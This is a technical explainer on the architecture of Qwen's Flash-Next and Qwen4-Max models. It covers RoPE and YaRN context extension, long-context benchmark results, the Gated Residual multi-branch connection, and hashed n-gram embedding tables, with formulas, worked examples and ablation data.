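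RoPE therefore rotates each pair at a different speed. Flash-Next rotates 64 of the 256 numbers in each query and key, which gives 32 pairs. Its configuration sets the speed of pair $i$, counting from zero, to

$$\theta_i = 10{,}000{,}000^{-i/32}$$

radians per token. The first pair turns by 57 degrees per token, which helps separate close neighbours. The last takes 38 million tokens to complete one turn, so it changes noticeably only over very long distances. The remaining 192 numbers have no rotation and compare content alone.

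### Why longer texts cause trouble, and how YaRN helps

In a text of 262,144 tokens, Flash-Next's native length, 22 of the 32 pairs complete at least one turn, so training on texts of that length covers all their possible angles. The fastest of the other ten gets only 64% of the way round. In a text four times as long, it turns more than two and a half times, and the attention layers receive angles that did not occur in training. On this pair, a token 408,000 places back also has the same angle as the current token.

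A simple remedy is to divide all positions by four, so that a million tokens cover the same range of angles as 262,144 did before. But this also slows the fast pairs. The first pair would turn only 14 degrees per token, making neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart.

YaRN, the method Qwen recommends for Flash-Next, mostly slows the pairs that cause the problem. It counts how many turns each pair makes within the original length. With the usual thresholds, pairs that make more than 32 turns keep their speed, and pairs that make less than one turn slow down by the full extension factor $s$. Those in between get a mixture:

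$$\theta_i' = \gamma_i\,\theta_i + (1 - \gamma_i)\,\frac{\theta_i}{s}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ falls from 1 for the faster pairs to 0 for the slower ones. In Flash-Next, 15 pairs stay the same, seven slow down partly and ten slow down fully. With a factor of four, the results for four of the pairs are:

| Pair | Tokens per turn | Turns in 262,144 tokens | Turns in 1,048,576 tokens | Turns in 1,048,576 tokens with YaRN |
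|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.3 | 41,700 | 166,900 | 166,900 |
| 15th | 7,260 | 36 | 145 | 145 |
| 23rd | 408,000 | 0.64 | 2.57 | 0.64 |
| 32nd | 38 million | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

Long texts also dilute attention, because more tokens share the same total weight. Suppose one relevant token scores 12 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Full attention gives it 38% of the weight among 262,144 tokens, but only 14% among a million. YaRN counters this by multiplying the rotated parts of the queries and keys by $0.1 \ln s + 1$, or 1.14 for a factor of four, which increases the differences between scores.

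QSA reduces dilution differently, by limiting attention to at most 2,051 tokens. In the same example, the relevant token would get 99% of the weight if the indexer selected it.

YaRN can make the model worse on short texts because the common open-source programs apply the same factor to every prompt, regardless of length. The model card Unsloth reproduces therefore recommends turning YaRN on only for long texts, and using a factor of two instead of four if texts are typically about 524,288 tokens long.

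### Leaving positions out

Removing RoPE would avoid the problem of unfamiliar angles. In Qwen's test, this did little harm until after post-training, when endless generation became much more common. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives no figures for this increase and doesn't explain its cause.

Olmo Hybrid's higher RULER score without RoPE doesn't contradict this, because RULER requires only short answers and would probably not reveal the problem that Qwen found. Endless generation is also an especially serious problem in a model that may reason for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

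RoPE doesn't prevent every such failure. To reduce endless repetition, Flash-Next's model card suggests a presence penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. The card warns that a high penalty can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

### The lengths used in training

Flash-Next's sparse training used sequences of 256,000 tokens, close to its native window of 262,144. YaRN extends the window to a million tokens, about four times as long as the sequences in its documented training.

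Qwen4-35B-A3B has a native window of 1,048,576 tokens. If Qwen uses "native" in the same sense for both models, the smaller one was probably trained on sequences of about that length, but the label alone doesn't prove it.

There is no clear evidence that Qwen4-Max trained on sequences of a million tokens. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* describes its pre-training but gives no sequence length. Alibaba probably had the means to do it. The Decoder reported that new techniques tripled the throughput of long-context training for Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's 2025 flagship, and made it possible to handle sequences of up to a million tokens. But Qwen also offers some models, such as Flash-Next, with context windows longer than the sequences they trained on.

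The context window must hold the model's output as well as the prompt. For demanding agent tasks, Qwen recommends allowing Flash-Next up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the final answer, which leaves about 607,000 of the million tokens for the prompt. In a long conversation, the model also keeps its reasoning from earlier messages by default, which takes up more of the window.

### How well the models use long texts

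It is unclear how well Qwen4-Max retrieves information from a million tokens. The Qwen team tested Flash-Next at that length on two benchmarks, RULER and MRCR.

RULER's tasks are artificial. In most of them, the model must find facts hidden in long filler text, while in others it must follow a chain of variables or identify the most frequent words. OpenAI's MRCR uses a long conversation in which a user makes the same request, such as for a poem about a particular animal, several times. The model must then reproduce one of the answers, such as the fifth poem. Qwen used the version with eight identical requests.

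MRCR measures how closely the output matches the correct text. A model that copied one of the eight answers at random would therefore score at least 12.5 on average.

| Test and length | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128,000 tokens | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER, 128,000–256,000 | 99.81 | 99.62 |
| RULER, 256,000–512,000 | 97.65 | 98.95 |
| RULER, 512,000–1 million | 90.08 | 93.00 |
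| MRCR, 128,000 | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| MRCR, 256,000 | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 512,000 | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 1 million | 20.71 | 26.44 |

Flash-Next does very well on both tests up to 256,000 tokens. Its MRCR score then drops from 93 to about 41 when the length doubles, and to 26 at a million tokens, which is only about twice the minimum for random copying.

Missed blocks cannot be the main cause of this drop, because full attention reads every token and scores even lower. QSA's advantage may come from less dilution. The drop begins just beyond the training length, which suggests that the model has trouble with unfamiliar distances. MRCR would be particularly sensitive to this, since its eight requests are identical and the model has to use their order to find the right answer.

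The Qwen team's description of these tests doesn't mention YaRN. If YaRN was off, the scores may understate what the model can do with the recommended settings. If it was on, it didn't solve the problem. The GDN layers could also be responsible, because they too were trained on sequences of only 256,000 tokens.

RULER scores fall much less, probably because many of the test's hidden facts have distinct labels that the model can search for. Even so, the error rate with QSA is 0.4% between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens and 7% above 512,000.

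Easier tests can miss the problem entirely. In 2024, Qwen2.5-Turbo scored 100% at finding a passkey, a short code hidden in a million tokens of irrelevant text. Qwen3-VL, a model for images and video, was tested on finding a single distinctive frame in a long video. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2025), it scored 100% up to 256,000 tokens and, with YaRN, 99.5% at a million tokens, or about two hours of video.

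Finding the only liability clause in a large set of contracts is similar to the passkey test. Finding the wording of that clause in the fifth of eight similar drafts is more like MRCR, and Flash-Next would be much less reliable at it beyond 256,000 tokens.

Retrieval tests are also weak evidence of whether a model can reason over everything it has read. Coding tests are closer to real work, and Flash-Next scored 58.7% on DeepSWE 1.1 and 62.5% on SWE-bench Pro. But Qwen ran both tests with a 256,000-token window, so the scores don't show what the model can do with a longer one. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 61.8% on DeepSWE 1.1, but that doesn't measure how well it uses its longer native window.

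How far Flash-Next's results apply to Qwen4-Max depends mostly on how Alibaba trained the larger model. If it also trained that model on sequences of no more than 256,000 tokens, a similar drop beyond that length would be unsurprising. If it used sequences of a million tokens, the model could do much better.

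## Gated Residual: four parallel paths between layers

Flash-Next adds to a token's hidden state twice in each of its 48 layers, once after the GDN or QSA block and once after the MoE block. An ordinary transformer would add all 96 results to the token's embedding in a single vector, but Flash-Next and Qwen4-Max keep four vectors for each token.

### What an ordinary residual connection does

A block with a residual connection computes a change and adds it to its input:

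$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) used this form to train very deep image networks. The addition needs no parameters of its own. Over several blocks, the sum becomes

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} f_i(x_i)$$

so whatever the hidden state contained at block $l$ is still part of the sum at block $L$.

The same addition helps in training. Training adjusts each block using a gradient, which measures how a small change in a number would affect the loss $E$. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived the gradient at block $l$ from the one at block $L$:

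$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} f_i(x_i)\right)$$

Because of the 1, the gradient from block $L$ reaches block $l$ at full strength, however little the blocks in between pass on. If each block instead multiplied the direct path by 0.9, only 0.004% of the signal would remain after 96 blocks. Kaiming He and colleagues tried a factor of 0.5 in a 110-layer image network, and training failed. When they also halved the blocks' outputs, the error rate was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the unscaled network.

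The 1 in this equation is the training shortcut that Deutscher describes, and it exists only because the same addition carries hidden states forward.

### How a single path gets crowded

Every block reads the same running sum, so what later blocks add can obscure an early result. Suppose the embedding and the 96 results each have length one and are at right angles. Their sum has a length of $\sqrt{97} \approx 9.8$. Transformers normally rescale the hidden state before a block reads it, which would leave the embedding at about a tenth of its original size. The block's matrices can still pick out an early result, but only if later results haven't used the same directions.

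Moving the rescaling doesn't solve the problem. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from ByteDance, describes a trade-off between the two usual positions. Rescaling just before each block keeps gradients strong, but the inputs of deep layers become very similar, so additional layers contribute less. Rescaling after each addition keeps the layers more distinct but weakens the gradients.

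### AltUp, Hyper-Connections and mHC

A wider hidden state can hold more information, but in a standard transformer the blocks must be as wide as the state, and doubling their width roughly quadruples the feed-forward computation. *Alternating Updates for Efficient Transformers* (Baykal, Cutler and colleagues, 2023) introduced AltUp, a method that widens only the state. AltUp splits the state into $K$ branches and runs each layer on just one of them, taking the branches in turn. It predicts the others with little computation, as weighted sums of the old branches, then corrects them using the prediction error on the branch the layer computed. This takes $K^2 + K$ learned numbers per layer, or 20 for four branches.

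On SQuAD, a question-answering test, a model with two branches was 87% faster than an ordinary model of the same accuracy. Four branches improved pre-training accuracy further at all three model sizes tested, but the smallest model's SQuAD score fell from 77.5 to 76.4. Baykal and colleagues point out that with more branches, each one's turn comes less often.

Hyper-Connections let every block use all the branches. With branches $R_1$ to $R_n$, a block reads a weighted sum and writes its output $y$ back to each branch, while a matrix $M$ mixes the branches with each other:

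$$x = \sum_i a_i R_i, \qquad R_i' = \sum_j M_{ij} R_j + b_i\, y$$

The weights can be fixed after training or computed from each token's hidden state. Zhu and colleagues tested the computed weights on a model with 1 billion parameters. The loss was 2.811 with an ordinary residual, 2.819 with one branch, 2.802 with two, 2.781 with four and 2.778 with eight. Four branches, the number Qwen uses, therefore give most of the gain. In a mixture of experts with 7 billion parameters, the method reached the same loss 1.8 times as fast.

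The matrix $M$ brings back the problem of scaling the direct path, because the model applies one such matrix after another. If each enlarged the signal by 10%, 96 of them would multiply it by about 9,400. The DeepSeek paper *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) reports a worst-case amplification of nearly 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose loss jumped unexpectedly after about 12,000 training steps.

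Their remedy, manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), allows only mixing matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. Each branch's new value is then a weighted average of the old values, and the total stays the same. If two branches hold 10 and 2, and each keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's, they become 9.2 and 2.8. Products of such matrices have the same properties, so repeated mixing cannot amplify the signal. In practice, the software only approximates the constraint by alternately rescaling rows and columns 20 times, which left a worst-case amplification of about 1.6.

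A drawback of averaging is that it makes the branches more alike. In the example, ten rounds would shrink the gap from 8 to about 0.9. Training can avoid this by keeping the mixing in $M$ close to zero.

The wider state also increases memory traffic. Xie and colleagues calculate that straightforward Hyper-Connections with four branches read 21 values and write 13 for each unit of layer width, while an ordinary residual reads two and writes one. They limited mHC's added training time to 6.7% by merging operations and recomputing some values. DeepSeek has since used mHC in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

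### How the Gated Residual works

The Gated Residual (GR) combines these branches with GatedNorm, which the Qwen team had developed for a different problem. In many language models, a few entries of the hidden state are far larger than the rest for nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that models use these outliers to control the scale of the other entries. RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, so a single huge entry shrinks the others. In the list (1, 1, 1, 100), the root mean square is about 50, so each 1 becomes about 0.02.

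GatedNorm multiplies each normalised entry by a learned gate between 0 and 1, so the model can shrink entries without an outlier. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, this reduced the largest value in the hidden state from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* sets out the full procedure for Flash-Next. All four branches start from the token's embedding and have $d = 2{,}560$ numbers each. Before a block runs, GR normalises each branch separately, with its own learned scale $\gamma_i$:

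$$\hat R_i = \text{RMSNorm}(R_i;\, \gamma_i)$$

It then joins the four results into one list of 10,240 numbers, written $\text{vec}(\hat R)$, and computes a gate for every one of them:

$$G = \sigma\left(W_u\, \text{SiLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} W_d\, \text{vec}(\hat R)\right)\right)$$

The matrix $W_d$ compresses the 10,240 numbers to 320, and $W_u$ expands them again. Going directly from 10,240 numbers to 10,240 gates would take 16 times as many parameters. The block's input is the average of the gated branches:

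$$x = \tfrac{1}{4} \sum_{i=1}^{4} G_i \odot \hat R_i$$

The block, which can be GDN, QSA or MoE, computes its output $y = f(x)$. GR adds this to every branch, scaled by one number per branch:

$$s = 2\,\sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{4} W_w\, \text{vec}(\hat R)\right), \qquad R_i' = R_i + s_i\, y$$

The write weights $s_i$ range from 0 to 2, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary addition. GR gates only what a block reads and writes. It has no mixing matrix, so nothing multiplies the old value $R_i$, and every branch keeps the direct path that He and colleagues described. They found that gates on that path raised the error of their image network.

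### One hidden state through one layer

Suppose each branch has only two numbers, every learned scale $\gamma_i$ is 1, and the token has reached a layer with a GDN block. The gate values below are invented, but the rest follows from the formulas.

| Branch | Before | Normalised | Read gates | Gated | Write weight | After GDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.10, 1.26) | 0.1 | (1.2, 6.9) |
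| 2 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.14, 0.10) | 1.0 | (9, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.20, 0.20) | 1.5 | (5, 0.5) |
| 4 | (3, −3) | (1, −1) | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.50, −0.10) | 0.5 | (4, −3.5) |

The gated branches sum to (0.94, 1.46), and the block's input is a quarter of that, (0.235, 0.365). If GDN returns (2, −1), branch 1 gains 0.1 times that output, (0.2, −0.1), and branch 3 gains 1.5 times it, (3, −1.5).

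The MoE block then repeats the procedure on the updated branches with its own gates. If the experts return (0, 2) and the write weights are 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1, the layer ends with (1.2, 7.1), (9, 1), (5, 2.5) and (4, −1.5). Branch 1 has hardly changed, so a much later layer can still read its earlier contents. The gate for the second number of branch 1 was open, at 0.9, while the gate for the first number of branch 2 was almost closed. Hyper-Connections would have to apply the same weight to both numbers of a branch.

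### What the ablations found

The Qwen team compared four designs in a model with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 560 billion tokens:

| Residual design | Loss | MATH | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.617 | 53.92 | 50.91 |
| mHC with fixed weights | 1.596 | 55.08 | 52.49 |
| mHC with weights predicted from the state | 1.594 | 59.54 | 54.47 |
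| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 61.18 | 54.66 |

Fixed weights lowered the loss by 0.021 and raised the average score by 1.58 points. Predicting the weights from the hidden state raised the average by another 1.98 points but lowered the loss by only another 0.002, so a designer who looked only at the loss would probably have kept the simpler fixed weights. All nine benchmarks improved in that second step, so chance is a less likely explanation, although the table doesn't report variation between runs.

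GR and mHC with predicted weights are similar in quality, so the Qwen team chose GR for its lower memory traffic and its stability. They found that giving each number its own read gate helped, but doing the same for write weights made almost no difference. Sigmoid gates also worked better than the tanh function used in the original Hyper-Connections.

Adding the mixing matrix to this design brought no significant improvement, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's results. Xie and colleagues attribute to the matrix 0.022 of the 0.027 by which Hyper-Connections lowered the loss. But they added it first, to a model whose blocks read all branches equally and wrote the same output to each. Without mixing, the branches in such a model stay identical and work exactly like a single branch. The 0.022 therefore includes the gain from making the branches differ at all, which the gates already do in GR.

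Other groups have also found that models largely keep their quality without the matrix. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites earlier reports of this, and *GHC* (2026) calls the version without the matrix Identity Hyper-Connections.

In Qwen's tests, a competing method called Attention Residuals had a slightly lower loss than GR when combined with GatedNorm. It lets each block attend to the separate outputs of all earlier blocks. In a 28-layer model, its loss was 1.762 without GatedNorm, the same as GR's, and 1.758 with it. But the last block in that model attends to 55 earlier outputs, while GR always has four branches. A variant that sums the outputs in groups of four reduces the number to attend to, but its loss was 1.768 with GatedNorm.

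The gain appears to hold in larger models. In a training run at the scale of Flash-Next, adding GR to the older Qwen3.5 design lowered the loss by 0.026 early on, after 276 billion tokens. The reduction was about the same in the 25-billion-parameter test. Xie and colleagues found that the advantage of mHC shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters. No published comparison covers models with trillions of parameters.

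### What the branches carry

Without mixing, each branch is a plain sum of earlier outputs, so the Qwen team could calculate how much of a block's input came from each earlier block. They did this for a 20-layer model with GR and for the same model without it.

One branch carried information across many layers. Blocks wrote to it heavily in the first layer and hardly changed it afterwards. Across five versions of the model, the typical path through this branch skipped 10.9 layers, compared with 3.4 to 3.9 for the other three. With GR, the first layer's GDN block supplied 13.8% of the sixteenth layer's attention input, up from 2.0% without it.

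The average distance barely changed, from 3.91 layers to 3.97. GR strengthened the shortest and longest paths and weakened those that skipped two to twelve layers. It also let one output reach different later layers at different strengths, which a single sum cannot do.

The strongest long paths led to attention layers. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that attention gathers long-range information that GDN layers compress away. However, the calculation measures the size of each contribution, and a large contribution isn't necessarily important. Testing the model with the long-range branch switched off would give stronger evidence.

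### Memory traffic and added parameters

The four branches don't enlarge the KV cache, because the model can discard them once a token has passed through the layers.

The model has to move the four branches in and out of memory at every block. At two bytes per number, one token's branches occupy 20,480 bytes. Reading and writing them once in each of 96 blocks moves about 3.9 megabytes, compared with 1 megabyte for an ordinary residual. That is tiny compared with the roughly 6 gigabytes of weights that a single token uses, but prefill handles many tokens at once. For a chunk of 16,000 tokens, the branches add up to 63 gigabytes of traffic, half as much as reading the whole backbone once at one byte per parameter.

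The Qwen team first tried to reduce this by limiting each block to the two branches with the highest gates. They tested this limit both from the start of training and from partway through. Pre-training loss and benchmark scores hardly changed, but quality was clearly worse after post-training, and varying the limit between layers didn't fix it. The paper gives neither figures nor a cause. The weaker branches may hold information that the pre-training benchmarks seldom require. *xHC* (2026) uses more branches instead, which makes sparse updates easier, but the Qwen team ruled that out because of the extra memory.

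Storing the branches in FP8, an 8-bit number format, worked better. It halves the traffic to about 2 megabytes per token, and the Qwen team reports almost no loss in quality. An 8-bit format can represent at most 256 values, so it suits numbers of similar size much better than a list with huge outliers. The gates in GR, GDN and attention keep the branches within a narrow range by limiting how much a block can write.

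GR's parameters are a further cost. SemiAnalysis confirms the four branches and the compressed size of 320 from Flash-Next's configuration. The two gate matrices, the write weights and the scales then come to

$$2 \times 320 \times 10{,}240 + 4 \times 10{,}240 + 4 \times 2{,}560 \approx 6.6 \text{ million}$$

per block, or 634 million for all 96. This agrees with the figure of about 0.6 billion in *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4*, the notes to a compressed version of the model. It is only 0.5% of the backbone, but every token uses all of it, so GR makes up about a tenth of the 6 billion active parameters. The read, write and mixing weights of mHC would need about 24 million parameters at the same width.

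For small batches, the gate weights probably add more overhead than the branches, which the Qwen team describes as GR's main overhead during inference. At two bytes per weight, reading the gate weights moves about 1.3 gigabytes, as much data as the 16-bit branches of about 320 tokens. With four tokens processed at once, LMSYS cut the time for a read from 12.4 to 6.0 microseconds and for a write from 4.2 to 2.1. Over 96 blocks, that would save about 0.8 milliseconds per pass through the model. In separate tests, the faster reads raised the whole model's throughput by 7.6% and the faster writes raised it by 5.5%.

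If Qwen4-Max also compresses the gates to an eighth of the branch width $d$, GR adds about $d^2$ parameters per block. The width is undisclosed, but a width of 8,192, for example, would add 67 million parameters per block, ten times as many as in Flash-Next.

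## N-gram embedding: 328 billion parameters in a lookup table

A token's ordinary embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so the layers have to work out from the surrounding text that "City" after "New York" is part of a name. This is almost always the case, but the model recomputes it each time. An n-gram embedding stores a second set of vectors for short sequences of tokens, which the model can look up instead of repeating that computation. Flash-Next uses sequences of two tokens (bigrams) and three tokens (trigrams), each ending at the current token.

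The n-gram embedding gives "bank" different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank". If the word that settles the meaning is four tokens back, the lookup doesn't include it, and the layers must determine the meaning from context, as they would without n-gram embedding.

The table's keys are sequences of tokens, not of characters as some press reports said. The table also doesn't work like a cache of saved results, because emptying a cache would slow a model without making it less accurate. In *Let the Gate Decide*, a study of how to compress such tables, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of Flash-Next's table to zero. The model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, fell from 39.6% to 26.7%.

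### How a phrase finds its rows

A vocabulary of 250,000 tokens allows 62.5 billion bigrams and about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ trigrams, far too many for each to have its own row. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* therefore uses hashing, in which a fixed formula turns the ID numbers of the tokens into a row number. In Engram, the DeepSeek method that Qwen builds on, the formula for a bigram has the form

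$$\text{row} = (a\,x_{t-1} \oplus b\,x_t) \bmod p$$

where $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ are the two token IDs, $a$ and $b$ are fixed constants, $p$ is the number of rows, and $\oplus$ (XOR) compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ.

Suppose "York" has the ID 5 and "City" has the ID 9, the constants are 3 and 7, and the table has 11 rows. For "York City", the formula gives 15 ⊕ 63 = 48, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so the model reads row 4. For "City York", it gives 27 ⊕ 35 = 56, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the model reads row 1.

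Many n-grams inevitably share a row. To limit the effect of these collisions, Flash-Next hashes each n-gram in eight ways, each with its own set of 20 million rows. If training includes 100 million different trigrams, each one shares each of its eight rows with about five others, but the chance that even one other trigram shares two or more of those rows is only about 7 in a million. Collisions make every row a little noisy, but the noise in each of a trigram's eight rows comes from different trigrams, which makes it easier for the model to filter out.

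Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, illustrates the lookup with the phrase "New York City". If each word is one token, the software forms the bigram "York City" and the trigram "New York City" when it reaches "City". It hashes each of them eight ways to get 16 row numbers. In Flash-Next, each row holds 160 numbers, and the software joins the 16 rows into one list of 2,560. In Qwen4-35B-A3B, each row holds 128, so the list has 2,048.

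### Adding the vector at layer 2

The rows for "New York City" are the same in every text, and collisions make them noisy. Before adding them to the hidden state, the model therefore checks how well they fit the context. Chen and colleagues give the formulas. The model multiplies the joined list $e$ by learned matrices to get one value $v$ and a separate key $k_m$ for each of the four residual branches $h_m$, then compares each key with its branch:

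$$v = W_V e, \qquad k_m = W_K^{(m)} e, \qquad z_m = \frac{\text{RMSNorm}(h_m) \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(k_m)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

$$\alpha_m = \sigma\left(\text{sign}(z_m)\sqrt{|z_m|}\right), \qquad u_m = \alpha_m v$$

The gate $\alpha_m$ sets how much of the value goes to branch $m$. With $d = 2{,}560$, and ignoring the learned scales in RMSNorm, a cosine of 0.1 between branch and key gives $z = 5.1$ and a gate of 0.90, while a cosine of −0.1 gives a gate of 0.10. Without the square root, the gates would be 0.99 and 0.01, so a slight mismatch would block almost all of the looked-up value.

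Flash-Next then adds a short convolution, which mixes in the gated values from three, six and nine tokens earlier. Each trigram covers three tokens, so the current position and these three earlier ones cover twelve consecutive tokens, which helps with names too long for one trigram. The layer adds the result to the branches just before its GDN block runs.

Chen and colleagues recorded the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which uses nearly the same formulas. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one branch had a gate of 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The gates also depend on context. In one layer, the sum of the squared gates for "a good" was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

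### The size of the table

The table in Flash-Next has 320 million rows of 160 numbers, or 51.2 billion parameters. That is 80 times the size of an ordinary embedding table with 250,000 entries of 2,560 numbers. Each of the 16 hashes has 20 million rows, and every possible n-gram maps to some of them, so Yotta Labs (2026) is wrong to describe it as a table of 20 million bigrams and trigrams. The model reads 2,560 values for each token, which equals 51.2 billion divided by 20 million.

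The 328 billion parameters in Qwen4-Max's n-gram embedding take up 656 gigabytes at two bytes each, on top of 4.8 terabytes for the backbone. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how it arranges them. Forty million rows per hash and 8,192 values per token would give 327.7 billion parameters, but so would 20 million rows per hash and 16,384 values per token.

The lookup adds little computation however many rows the table has. In Flash-Next, the value matrix and the four key matrices have about 33 million parameters in total, roughly 0.5% of the active ones.

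### Why the table can stay in ordinary memory

Unlike the choice of experts, the row numbers depend only on the input tokens, so the software can compute them before the first layer runs. This lets it keep the table in host memory (the server's ordinary RAM) and copy the needed rows to the GPU while the GPU computes layer 1.

Qwen put the lookup at layer 2 because that position was best for speed and the choice made little difference to quality. The team tried seven positions with the same number of table parameters, and the loss was between 1.541 and 1.544 at every one, compared with 1.585 without a table. Layer 2 had the highest average score, 47.94, and layer 25 was next, half a point behind. Dividing the table between layers 2 and 25 lowered the loss by another 0.001 but didn't raise the average score.

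If a model with 48 layers writes 100 tokens per second, each layer takes about 0.2 milliseconds, which is plenty of time to fetch 16 rows from RAM. Reading a prompt needs many more rows at once, but the delay is still small. For a block of 8,192 tokens in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Chen and colleagues measured 3.9 milliseconds per lookup layer with the table in host memory and 3.1 with it in GPU memory. Processing the whole block took about 640 milliseconds.

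The saving in GPU memory is much larger. On a server with eight GPUs, keeping DeepSeek's table in GPU memory takes up 23.6 gibibytes (about 25 gigabytes) of each GPU's memory and leaves room for only a ninth of the KV cache that would otherwise fit. On a home computer, keeping the table of an 8-bit Qwen4-35B-A3B on a solid-state drive reduces the memory needed for the model's weights from 62.3 to 40.5 gigabytes, according to Unsloth.

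InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* reports that a more compressed version of the model generated about 127 tokens per second on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory, with the table in RAM or on a drive. Forcing the table onto the card made the model 60 times slower, probably because the card didn't have room for both the table and the rest of the model.

A drive is less suitable for a busy service. To generate one token in each of 1,000 conversations, the model needs 16,000 rows in the time it takes to run a single layer. A drive that handles a million small reads per second would take 16 milliseconds to read them.

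Each server running Qwen4-Max would need 656 gigabytes of host RAM for the table at two bytes per number, or 328 at one. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes letting several servers share one copy of such a table over CXL, a fast connection standard for memory. Chen and colleagues report that this was nearly as fast as local RAM.

Compressing the table also saves space. PopQA accuracy stayed at 39.55% when Flash-Next's table was stored at 3.3 bits per number instead of eight, but fell to 38.89% at 2.2 bits and 37.06% at 1.1 bits. If 3.3 bits worked equally well for Qwen4-Max, its table would need about 135 gigabytes.

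Chen and colleagues also found a way to read fewer bits. A 1-bit version of a row is accurate enough to compute the gate, so the software reads the finer detail only for the lookups that matter most. With an average of 2.1 bits per lookup, Flash-Next scored 39.38%.

Choosing which lookups to refine based on how often the model uses their rows worked worse than choosing at random. The most common bigrams are mainly function words and stock phrases, which get small gates, while rare names get large ones. This may be why the Qwen team saw no consistent gain from dividing the table's rows by frequency.

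### A larger table lowers the loss but not the error rate

The Qwen team kept the experts fixed and enlarged the table in steps. The sizes below are multiples of the ordinary vocabulary of 250,000 entries, and the last two columns average the team's benchmark scores:

| Table size | Loss | Two Chinese tests | Seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 67.5 | 45.2 |
| 20 times | 1.553 | 72.0 | 48.0 |
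| 50 times | 1.541 | 72.3 | 48.2 |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 73.2 | 47.9 |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 74.1 | 47.4 |

The smallest table gives nearly all of the improvement on the seven other tests. Enlarging the table from 50 to 200 times the vocabulary size lowers the loss by another 0.015, but the average score on those tests falls by almost a point. Only the Chinese scores keep rising, and the team doesn't explain why.

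A bigger table probably helps most with predicting the next token of a name or a set phrase. These tokens are common enough in ordinary text that predicting them better lowers the average loss, but solving a mathematics problem rarely depends on them. The MATH score peaked at 37.4 with the smallest table and fell to 35.3 with the largest.

If these multiples count the rows for each hash, Flash-Next's table is 80 times the size of the vocabulary. Most scores had already levelled off in that range, so the main evidence for making the table that large comes from the loss and the Chinese results.

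When table entries replace experts under a fixed parameter budget, the pattern is different. Perplexity here is for text from outside the training domains:

| Share of parameters in the table | Loss | Perplexity | MMLU | C-Eval | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.202 | 5.55 | 68.25 | 70.78 | 58.32 |
| 10% | 1.200 | 5.54 | 68.15 | 70.93 | 57.49 |
| 25% | 1.197 | 5.55 | 67.71 | 70.71 | 56.22 |
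| 50% | 1.201 | 5.59 | 67.75 | 72.49 | 56.66 |

The best split depends on the measure. The loss is lowest with a quarter of the parameters in the table, C-Eval is highest with half, and MMLU and the multilingual MMMLU are highest with no table. Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but the results don't suggest that parameters are better used in a table than in experts.

The argument for the table is that its parameters need almost no computation and no GPU memory, so Qwen could add them to Flash-Next without removing experts.

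### What a model loses without its table

Zeroing the table shows which answers depend on it. Chen and colleagues did this with both Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and measured the change in percentage points:

| Test | Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (mostly obscure subjects) | −12.9 | −36.8 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | −9.7 | −14.4 |
| NQ-open (questions typed into a search engine) | −5.2 | −9.3 |
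| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | −4.5 | −8.1 |

DeepSeek's model still wrote well-formed answers but got the facts wrong. It lost about 70% of its PopQA accuracy, while Flash-Next lost a third. DeepSeek's table is almost four times as large, which may explain part of the difference.

These losses overstate what the table adds. The experiment with a fixed parameter budget suggests that a model trained without the table would have stored some of the same facts in its experts.

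Kellogg sees the table as a step towards separating obscure knowledge from a small reasoning core. The evidence for a clean split is mixed. In DeepSeek's early Engram research, switching off the lookup removed 56 to 71% of the score on tests of factual recall but only 7 to 19% on reading comprehension, which fits the idea. But it also removed 38% of the score on GSM8K and 64% on MATH. We can't tell from this test whether the table holds some of what the model needs for mathematics or the later layers work badly without an input they were trained with.

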